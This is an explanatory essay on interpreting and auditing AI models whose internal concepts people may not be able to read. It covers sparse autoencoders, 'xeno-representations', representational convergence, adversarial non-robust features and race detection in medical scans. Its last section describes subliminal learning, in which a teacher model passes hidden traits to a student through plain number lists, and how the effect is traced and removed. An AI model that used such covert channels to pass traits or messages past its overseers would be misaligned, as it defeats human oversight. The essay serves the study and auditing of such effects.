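# Explaining AI models in representations humans cannot read, and auditing such explanations

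## What makes an explanation of a model readable or unreadable?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. The networks behind chatbots hold billions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of a network can inspect all of them and rerun any computation exactly, but this seldom explains why the network gave one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out why by studying a network's internal computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out how odd it is for scientists to know everything about a network at the level of arithmetic and still not understand it.

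In most work in the field, researchers find some part of the network, work out what it responds to, and give it a label in human language, such as "refusal" or "plural noun". These explanations are readable, meaning that a trained person can follow them and use them to predict what the model will do. Readable explanations can be in words, diagrams or ordinary mathematics. An explanation could also be unreadable, in a precise format that a program can use but no person can follow as a whole. Whether anyone needs unreadable explanations depends on what goes on inside the networks.

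### From inputs to features

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in their survey of the field. The model works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a list of numbers for each token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the list. One kind of component, the attention head, brings in information from other tokens; another, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at a single token. If h(n) is the list after layer n, then

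h(n) = h(n − 1) + attention update + perceptron update.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one input. The model converts the last layer's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

The obvious way to study an activation is one entry, or neuron, at a time. This often works badly, because a single neuron can respond to things that have nothing to do with each other. One neuron in an image model responded to a mix of cats and cars. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more patterns than they have entries, so that the patterns have to share. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across the whole activation that they treat as single units of what the model represents. A feature is often a direction: a fixed set of weights, one per entry. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the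 results shows how strongly the feature is present. On this picture an activation h is approximately a sum,

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …,

where each f is a direction and each a is its strength on the input at hand. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that do not fit it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of such directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list z, often four to eight times as long, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from z. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small:

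(squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries of z).

The second term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero, so the network has to rebuild each activation from a few features. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest entries, commonly between 32 and 150 of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses either version is committed to the theory that features are linear and that few are active at once. The resulting dictionary of features therefore reflects these assumptions as well as the model.

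### How researchers attach labels

A sparse autoencoder produces directions and strengths. It does not produce meanings, and researchers have to supply those separately.

One common way to interpret a feature is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is strongest, and look for what they have in common. But examples do not settle what a concept means, which is an old problem in philosophy. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) gives the case of an image network that seems to have learned the concept "airplane" but may instead be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both interpretations fit every picture collected, and they would differ only on other pictures.

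Reading examples by hand is also slow. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2. To score an explanation, a model is given a text and only the explanation of the neuron, and predicts how active the neuron will be on that text. The score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations. Researchers now apply much the same procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders.

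A label can score well because it fits the inputs on which a neuron is active, even if the neuron doesn't do what the label suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a harder test that treats each label as a causal claim. If the label is right, changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied.

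To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept, such as positive sentiment, then gathers texts that do and do not have it and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, though the model may not use it. To find out, researchers have to remove the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A powerful enough probe may also pick up accidental patterns, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and check that it does much worse.

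All of these methods need a human phrase, the probe before it starts and the labelling procedure at the end. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that the methods therefore favour whatever people can already name. If they are right, a long list of successfully labelled features is weak evidence that the model contains nothing else.

### A variable without a name

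Suppose that researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a language model and find a feature, Z17, that they cannot label. The example is invented, but researchers perform the same operations on real features. They can locate Z17 because they have its direction, and they can measure it by computing its strength at every token of any text. They can also change it by adding some of the direction to the activations, or taking it away, and then letting the model continue. When the model is working as an agent, using software tools to complete a task, raising Z17 makes it stop more often to ask the user for confirmation, and removing Z17 makes it ask less often.

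The passages on which Z17 is strongest include a clause from a lease, some chess commentary, a few lines of code and part of a knitting pattern. Z17 is zero on most other leases and knitting patterns. Every label anyone proposes for it fails on the next batch of texts.

Pierucci and colleagues use "designation" for picking out an internal structure by an identifier, a set of coordinates or a procedure, and "semantic interpretation" for saying in human concepts what distinction the structure encodes. The researchers in the example have designated Z17 but have not interpreted it. This is normal in science, where researchers often measure and manipulate things well before they can say what those things are.

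However, an entry in a dictionary is not enough to designate a structure in a model. The features a sparse autoencoder extracts depend on its initial settings, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may have no causal role or may be illusory. Pierucci and colleagues therefore ask for a structure that researchers can find again across a defined set of contexts, and that has stable effects when manipulated which random directions do not have.

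A variable without a name, such as Z17, is harder to study as well as harder to talk about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions under which an activation represents a property: it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and an experimenter can cause a predictable mistake by inserting the information where it does not belong. Researchers can test all three for a property such as "the text is in French". For Z17, they can show that the model uses something. But because they do not know what the property is, they cannot assemble texts that have it and texts that lack it, or say what would count as a mistake.

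### Three ways to be unreadable

Every label for Z17 might fail because people lack a word for what it tracks, even if they could learn to recognise it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, compare such cases to the Dutch "gezelligheid", a warm and sociable cosiness for which English has no single word. They propose that researchers coin neologisms, new words for machine concepts or for human concepts they want to teach machines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set an encouraging precedent in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, where they extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. But as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, coining a word is not enough to make people understand the concept. "Z17" is itself a new word, and people cannot understand it until they learn what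 it applies to.

An explanation might also be unreadable because it needs too many words, even if all of them are familiar. Z17 might track a condition with ten thousand clauses and exceptions, each in plain English. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description in natural language may exist for any concept, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one". The extreme case is the network itself. Its numbers and the order of its operations are a complete and exact account of what it does, and every step is multiplication, addition or something not much harder, but no one can hold the whole account in mind. OpenAI listed both possibilities among the limits of the method Bills and colleagues developed there: a neuron's behaviour might be impossible to describe succinctly, or the neuron might stand for a concept that people do not understand or have words for.

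The last possibility is that Z17 tracks a distinction that no person could learn, however well taught. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such distinctions alien concepts. They also formulate the contrary view, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in the relevant class, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. On this view, good explanations and cognitive tools can overcome human limits of memory, speed and attention, so people could eventually understand an account that was merely long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave others to define the "relevant class". The field relies on this conjecture but has not tested it.

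These possibilities call for different responses. If people only lack a word for a concept, researchers can try to teach it to them. If the account is too long, researchers can try to compress it or build better tools. If the concept is truly alien, people can only check claims about it from the outside. A failed attempt at labelling does not reveal which case applies, so a team that has spent a year trying to label Z17 may still not know which response it needs.

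### The spaces H, M and X

Pierucci and colleagues give the problem a simple formal shape. Let M be the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. Let H, the human-interpretable space, be the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. The remainder is

X = M \ H,

which means everything in M that is not in H. They call the members of X xeno-representations.

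A property belongs to M only if the model represents and uses it, meaning that something in the model reliably tracks the property and the model's computation depends on it. Without this requirement, M would include arbitrary properties, because any set of possible activations defines a property in the mathematical sense, even a set chosen at random.

H lies wholly inside M, so a human concept that the model lacks is in neither H nor X. In earlier work, Schut and colleagues used H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows, and drew the two as overlapping circles. Their region M − H corresponds most closely to X.

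The sizes of H and X depend on how strictly we read "adequately". Hewitt and colleagues expect that close inspection would show differences even between human and machine concepts that seem to coincide, such as our concept of sentiment and a model's. If an adequate description had to capture such differences, H would shrink to almost nothing. On a loose standard, a rough description of the texts that activate Z17 might count as adequate, and X would shrink instead. Pierucci and colleagues set no threshold, and this causes a problem for one of their own hypothetical examples, the "echoid". It is an internal structure that makes distant words in a text more likely to share some feature of their spelling. They say that people could describe this regularity completely, which by their definition would seem to place it in H.

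X also changes over time. A chess concept that only AlphaZero has belongs to X until a grandmaster learns it, and then moves to H. Pierucci and colleagues expect some xeno-representations to become understandable in this way, so X is broader than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's alien concepts. Showing that X has members today would not show that any of them will stay there permanently.

The more important question is whether X contains anything that affects how models behave. Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that possible distinctions outnumber finite descriptions, but they treat which distinctions trained models use as an empirical question. If X does contain something like Z17, there is also the question of whether anyone can check a claim about it. For example, a developer might report that Z17 governs when its agent asks for confirmation. An audit is a check, by someone other than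 the producer of an explanation, that the explanation is true of the model and covers the behaviour in question. The auditor would have to check the developer's claim without knowing what Z17 means.

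## Must models use distinctions that no human concept matches?

General principles alone do not settle whether a capable model must contain something like Z17. Some writers argue from them that it must. Others argue that it cannot, or that people could learn to understand anything it did contain. If either side were right, an auditor would know what to expect before examining a model. But each argument also needs a premise about what trained networks do or what people can learn, which those principles do not supply.

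### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues start from the set of all internal states a network could be in at one point in its computation. They count any subset of these states as a property. Their argument has four steps.

1. A description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics, code or a mixture. Such strings are countable, which means that they could all appear on one endless numbered list.
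2. Each description picks out at most one property, so people can describe only countably many properties.
3. By Cantor's theorem, a set always has more subsets than members. If the set of states is infinite, its subsets are too numerous for any numbered list.
4. Therefore some properties have no description.

The reasoning is valid, but real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. If there are N states, there are 2^N properties, because each state can be in or out of the subset. Anyone could in principle describe any of these properties by listing its members, so step 4 no longer holds. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a gap in complexity remains. Most properties have no description much shorter than the full list. Fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than ten bits shorter than N bits, because there are too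 few short strings to describe the rest.

Suppose a network with 7 billion parameters has activations with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each. One activation then takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so N, the number of possible activations, is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. Describing a typical property of these activations would take about N bits, more than any computer could store.

However, a network cannot use a typical property. Whatever it computes, it computes from its parameters. A network with k parameters of b bits each is fully specified by kb bits and the code that runs it. Here that comes to

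7,000,000,000 × 16 = 112 billion bits,

or about 14 gigabytes. To single out one distinction, such as whether Z17 is above some threshold, we add its direction and the threshold, which take another 65,552 bits. The whole description fits on a memory stick, and it settles exactly which activations and which texts fall on each side of the line. The properties that are too complex to describe are therefore ones that the network could not be using.

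Pierucci and colleagues give an example of a description that works: the states in which the refusal direction exceeds a threshold. The description works just as well if we replace the refusal direction with Z17's, although nobody knows what Z17 means. So they compare properties with descriptions, whereas X depends on comparing distinctions with human concepts.

It is still unclear how long a useful description would be and whether people could learn the distinction. A distinction can be easy to describe but impossible to learn, or easy to learn but hard to describe. For example, a cryptographic hash is a standard procedure that scrambles a text into a number. "Texts whose hash is even" is a short description, but nobody could learn to sort texts that way by reading them. Most people recognise a friend's face at once, but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

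Pierucci and colleagues also appeal to universal approximation theorems, which show that, under certain conditions, large enough networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Those conditions don't require the function to make sense to people, so the design of networks permits distinctions that no human concept matches. Pierucci and colleagues accept that training might still never produce such distinctions, and they leave the question to experiment.

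### Does superhuman skill require new concepts?

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, argues that a system trained to do a task well will form whatever abstractions help most. For some tasks, better abstractions than the ones people use probably exist, so a system that outperforms people has likely found them.

According to the essay, models are unlikely to use alien concepts for everyday objects but very likely to use them in theoretical science and mathematics. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, but our idea of a dog has hardly changed, and there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. Alien concepts also seem likely in specialised domains, where people invent concepts for a purpose, as they invented the pawn for chess.

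Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that matching human performance does not show that a network shares human concepts. A network that separates sweaters from shoes might get the right answers from their shape, but it might also get them from pleats and laces, a fabric texture that people never attend to, or a background colour that happens to go with sweaters in the training pictures. Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do.

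Greater skill is weak evidence of different concepts, because skill can also come from speed, memory or the number of agents working on a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pierucci and colleagues report that about ten thousand agents exchanged millions of messages during the work, and that OpenAI also wrote the solution in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Every new term in Lean has to be defined from earlier ones, so even a proof that no mathematician had found can be written in terms that mathematicians could learn. The models may have used stranger distinctions while searching for the proof, but the finished proof is not evidence either way. AlphaZero's chess concepts are better evidence that greater skill brings different concepts, although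 grandmasters could learn them.

The usual reply is that language models, unlike AlphaZero, learn from human writing. To predict what people will write, a model has to track much of what people track. Later training selects for answers that people like. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers whether learning a language is the same as learning the concepts its words express, and calls this view partly correct. Pierucci and colleagues also expect models' concepts to overlap largely with human ones for these reasons.

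Even if most of a model's distinctions match human concepts, some can remain that don't. A model performs many intermediate computations between reading a text and predicting the next word, and training rewards them only for leading to good predictions. Human text therefore constrains these computations less than it constrains the model's inputs and outputs.

The reply also depends on how much of the training is imitation. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and then trained for success at a task. The agents' messages stayed useful to each other but drifted from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints. The experiment studied messages rather than internal distinctions, so it only suggests that models trained more on task success and less on human text would be less inclined to use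 human concepts.

### Are models converging?

If every good model came to represent the world in the same way, and people represented it that way too, there would be little room for distinctions that no human concept matches. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first of these conditions. It proposes that networks with different training goals, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption both reflect the same world, so models of either should come to represent that world. The paper also suggests that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

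To measure agreement, they take a set of items and find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's activations. The score is

alignment = average over items of (number of neighbours the models share ÷ k).

Comparisons between a vision model and a language model use pictures with captions. The vision model gets the picture and the language model gets the caption. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a standard set of tasks agreed with each other more than the weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models.

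Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size can distort such comparisons. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of items rather than just neighbours. With n items and activations of d entries, these global measures give even unrelated models a score of roughly d/n, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck.

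Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair the pictures with the wrong captions, recompute the score, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this 200 times in their standard set-up. This gives a threshold τ that mismatched pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative.

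The paper applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between one common global measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours, but the reverse does not hold.

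Even agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the measurement with more items. With 1,024 captioned pictures and k = 10, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Pairs of models that took the same kind of input continued to agree as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

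Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of this dispute comes from using tests of different strictness, since two models can pass a loose test and fail a strict one. If k stays at 10 while the collection grows, the test covers ever shorter distances, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction for the search over layers can make the global trend vanish. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected global measure still rose with the size of the language model.

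*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared models' spanning trees, which link all the items using the shortest possible total length. It found that these trees converge, which would be a kind of global agreement. But in the pairs that Shi and colleagues examined, about 88% of the links that two models shared merely joined an item to its nearest neighbour. They regard global convergence as an open question.

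### From agreement between models to agreement with people

Pierucci and colleagues point out that even if the Platonic hypothesis is fully true, two models could converge on a distinction that no human concept matches. Finding Z17 in every large model would give us better reason to think it important, but would not help us read it.

To draw a conclusion about people, we must also assume that the representations models converge on match human concepts. Huh and colleagues cite some evidence for this, including studies in which networks' representations resembled brain activity and others in which models' measures of image similarity matched people's judgments. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, treats the resemblance to brains as a separate prediction: if models approach reality, and brains represent it too, then larger and more broadly trained models should match brain data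 better. This prediction needs its own tests, because agreement between two models does not show that either matches the brain.

Models' concepts may match people's only to a limited extent, because people and models learn from different inputs. Huh and colleagues note that different senses capture different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. If people and models differ in the way Koepke and colleagues' image and text models do, they will share broad categories, and any distinctions like Z17 will be in the finer detail. This is an extrapolation, because Koepke and colleagues did not compare models with people.

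More accurate models might also diverge from human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the success of neural networks would be a miracle if their representations did not roughly correspond to things in the world, and they suggest that this correspondence could explain convergence. But the world may contain regularities that people have never noticed, and a model could become more accurate by representing them.

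*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar structure does not establish what the structure represents. An "airplane" feature might appear in every vision model and still respond to shiny tubes in all of them. Alignment scores are also averages over whole activations, so two models, or a model and a brain, could score well even if each used some distinctions that the other lacked.

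### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea of untranslatable concepts in the 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. A conceptual scheme is a way of dividing up the world, and Davidson assumes that having one goes with having a language. A completely alien scheme would then be an untranslatable language whose sentences are largely true. However, we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it, as when we say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if snow is white. Without a translation, Davidson argues, we cannot make sense of the claim that the sentences are true, and we have no good reason to think the noises are a language.

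Davidson also considers partial failure, where we can translate most of a language but not all. To translate anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. If a sentence then seems wrong, we can say that the speaker has a different concept, or the same concept and a false belief. Davidson holds that the evidence cannot determine which is right.

The argument about complete failure has little bearing on X, because language models write fluent English and nobody proposes that all their distinctions are alien. Partial failure is more relevant. Suppose someone suggests that Z17 means "a commitment is about to fall due". The label fits the lease and some of the chess commentary but not the knitting pattern. We could conclude that Z17 tracks something else, or that it tracks commitments and the model makes mistakes about knitting. If behaviour were our only evidence, Davidson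 would say that nothing determines which conclusion is right.

But researchers can study more than a model's behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter may use only behaviour, with the philosopher David Lewis, whose version of the project can also use internal mechanisms. Researchers can locate Z17 and change it without translating it.

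*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) gives two further replies. First, we might see that a creature is intelligently sorting objects into categories even though none of our concepts match them. Second, Davidson's method needs a subject with beliefs and desires, or something like them. An AI system might lack these, and the method would then produce no translation even if the system had contents of its own. According to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Davidson concludes in such a case that whatever the creature does is not a language.

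A distinction belongs to M if the model represents and uses it, whether or not anyone can translate it. Davidson's argument would rule out X only if nothing counted as a distinction unless we could translate it. A follower of Davidson could refuse to call Z17 a concept, or deny that it means anything, but the auditor would still have a variable that changes what the agent does.

### What explanatory optimism needs

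The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the view that people could understand all, or at least most, of what matters to a model's behaviour. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare minds to general-purpose computers, any of which can simulate any other given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are universal in a similar way, and can understand any other mind in the same class.

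People are universal in the computational sense, since a person with enough paper and time could run a neural network by hand. A network with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which would take around 440 years at one per second without stopping. The person would then know which token came next, but probably not why. Simulating a network is therefore not enough for understanding it, and computational universality alone does not show that people could understand any network.

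In particular, there has to be an account of the network that is far shorter than its parameters and made of parts that people can learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that some compression should be possible, because a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities, which allow shorter descriptions. They also warn that a shorter description, such as a zip file, is not always easier to understand. A network might compress well into a form that only a program could use.

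One important concept that people could never learn would refute the strong version of the principle. The weak version allows for some such concepts because it covers only "most", which the paper suggests measuring as the share of variation explained. The weak version may not be enough for an auditor. If Z17 matters only in the rare cases where an agent is about to do something irreversible, an account could explain nearly all of the agent's behaviour and leave those cases out.

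It is also hard to see what would refute either version. When people fail to learn a concept, a defender can always say they needed a better explanation or more time. The principle excludes very little until someone defines the class of minds it covers.

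## Do models act on patterns that people cannot see?

In experiments, researchers have found networks whose behaviour depends on patterns in photographs, medical scans and lists of numbers that people looking at the same data do not notice. But researchers have since described some of these patterns fairly well.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. For example, an altered picture of a dog still looks the same to people, but the network classifies it as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations often change real patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the correct label. Researchers had previously tended to treat these errors as accidents of training or of the enormous number of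 possible images.

In their paper, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rather than a pattern in the activations. Suppose that there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and that f averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0,

so that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary alters every image, within a fixed limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails under such alterations.

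To see whether a network could learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a strange training set:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a target class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary classifier classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and repeat for the other images.
4. Train a new classifier on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

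The classifier that learned from the altered images, with randomly chosen targets, reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. On a subset of the larger ImageNet collection, the classifier reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

In a harder version, the target followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". Anyone who learned from the visible content would then call dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. The classifier still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet. In the random version, the alterations might have leaked a little visible information about the target, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Goh that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule answers this concern because visible information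 would mostly have lowered accuracy.

Some adversarial examples have another cause. Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool one network but do not transfer to others and cannot be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This is a reason to doubt how widely useful the features are, but classifiers still relied on them.

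Ilyas and colleagues also give a readable account of how such features arise. They model the two classes as bell curves with opposite centres, μ and −μ, and the same spread Σ. The best classifier is the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the measurements in x are independent, the classifier multiplies each one by its average in the class centred at μ, divides by its variance, and takes the sign of the sum.

For example, suppose measurement A averages +5 in one class and −5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5, while B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They separate the classes equally well, but A gets a weight of 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 and B gets 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10. A typical member of the positive class scores 0.2 × 5 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering A by 0.3 only lowers the score to 1.94, but lowering B by 0.3 lowers it to −1 and flips the answer.

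Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found directions like B in image data. The images vary little along these directions, which help ordinary classifiers but not robust ones. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved that standard training mainly learns non-robust features when the data contain many of them and robust features are sparse.

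This mathematics describes the kind of pattern involved, but not what separates cats from dogs in a particular collection. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people already have words for what these features respond to. Hewitt and colleagues are more pessimistic, and give adversarial examples as a simple case that people will not be able to reason about. They may well be right about unaided eyesight, since teaching is unlikely to help someone see a change below the threshold of vision. But a program can measure such a change, and people can reason about the measurements. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, and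 that the remedy is to train models differently.

### Race in medical scans

Researchers knew which alterations they had made to the photographs. But networks have detected a pattern in medical scans that nobody added or has managed to isolate.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. Radiologists widely believe that this is almost impossible, although the study did not test them. A network's score is the chance that it rates a random patient from a racial group as more likely to belong to that group than a random patient from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. For Black patients, chest X-ray networks still scored 0.96 to 0.98 on collections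 they had not trained on.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain the result with things doctors already measure. Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, breast density and age gave 0.61, and recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, left the X-ray scores at about 0.95. Disease may still contribute, because a network trained on data with equal rates of disease scored only 0.75.

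The researchers also could not find the signal in any one part of the image. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, networks still performed well on images that the radiologists no longer recognised as X-rays. Networks also beat chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

The networks may combine a great many weak cues, each of which a radiologist could name, so that a full explanation would be too long to read. Or they might use a single cue that no one has a word for, or one that people could not learn to see. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities, and Gichoya and colleagues say only that a combination of known factors could be partly responsible.

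*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The networks seemed to infer race by predicting known confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. This makes a readable explanation of the X-ray result more plausible, but ultrasound videos are a different kind of image, and the X-ray networks did work across institutions.

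Researchers trained these networks specifically to predict race. A network trained to diagnose disease might contain the same information without using it. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that some do use it, because earlier studies found that diagnostic networks perform worse for some racial groups, but they did not test this. They recommend that developers compare a system's performance across groups, which an auditor can do without knowing what the cue is.

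### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, researchers know what the hidden pattern conveys because they chose it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers and trained a student, a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student's answer was "owl" more often than before the training.

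Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, repeated the experiment with cats and 100,000 lists. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 39% for students of a cat-hating teacher. This suggests that the students picked up mostly the topic. The teacher's attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

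The effect usually requires teacher and student to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later work has found some transfer between different models when the training prompts cover many subjects.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise: one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simple case shows why. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's be θ + Δ, with Δ small. On an input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how each output responds to each weight. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's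 weights by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, we multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ × ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever x is about. The argument holds only if the models share a starting point, because in a different model the same change in outputs may not correspond to the same change in weights.

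The theorem shows that transfer is possible but not how strong it will be. A teacher that differs from the student only in its instructions has the same weights as the student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer preferences between language models. Transfer required training methods that adjust the step size for each weight.

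Zur and colleagues proposed that the signal is carried by numbers entangled with particular animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after removing the entangled numbers. They traced it to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens, and skipping these positions during training mostly removed the effect. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' stated favourite animal without using a teacher. They trained the models on random numbers, leaving out those they calculated would push the model away from a chosen animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so there is no fixed code that a person could learn to read in the lists.

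The signal is much simpler inside the model, where a single direction in the activations explains much, but not all, of the effect. Blank and colleagues computed this direction as the average difference between the model's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, but training on numbers from a teacher with neutral instructions did not. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the behaviour.

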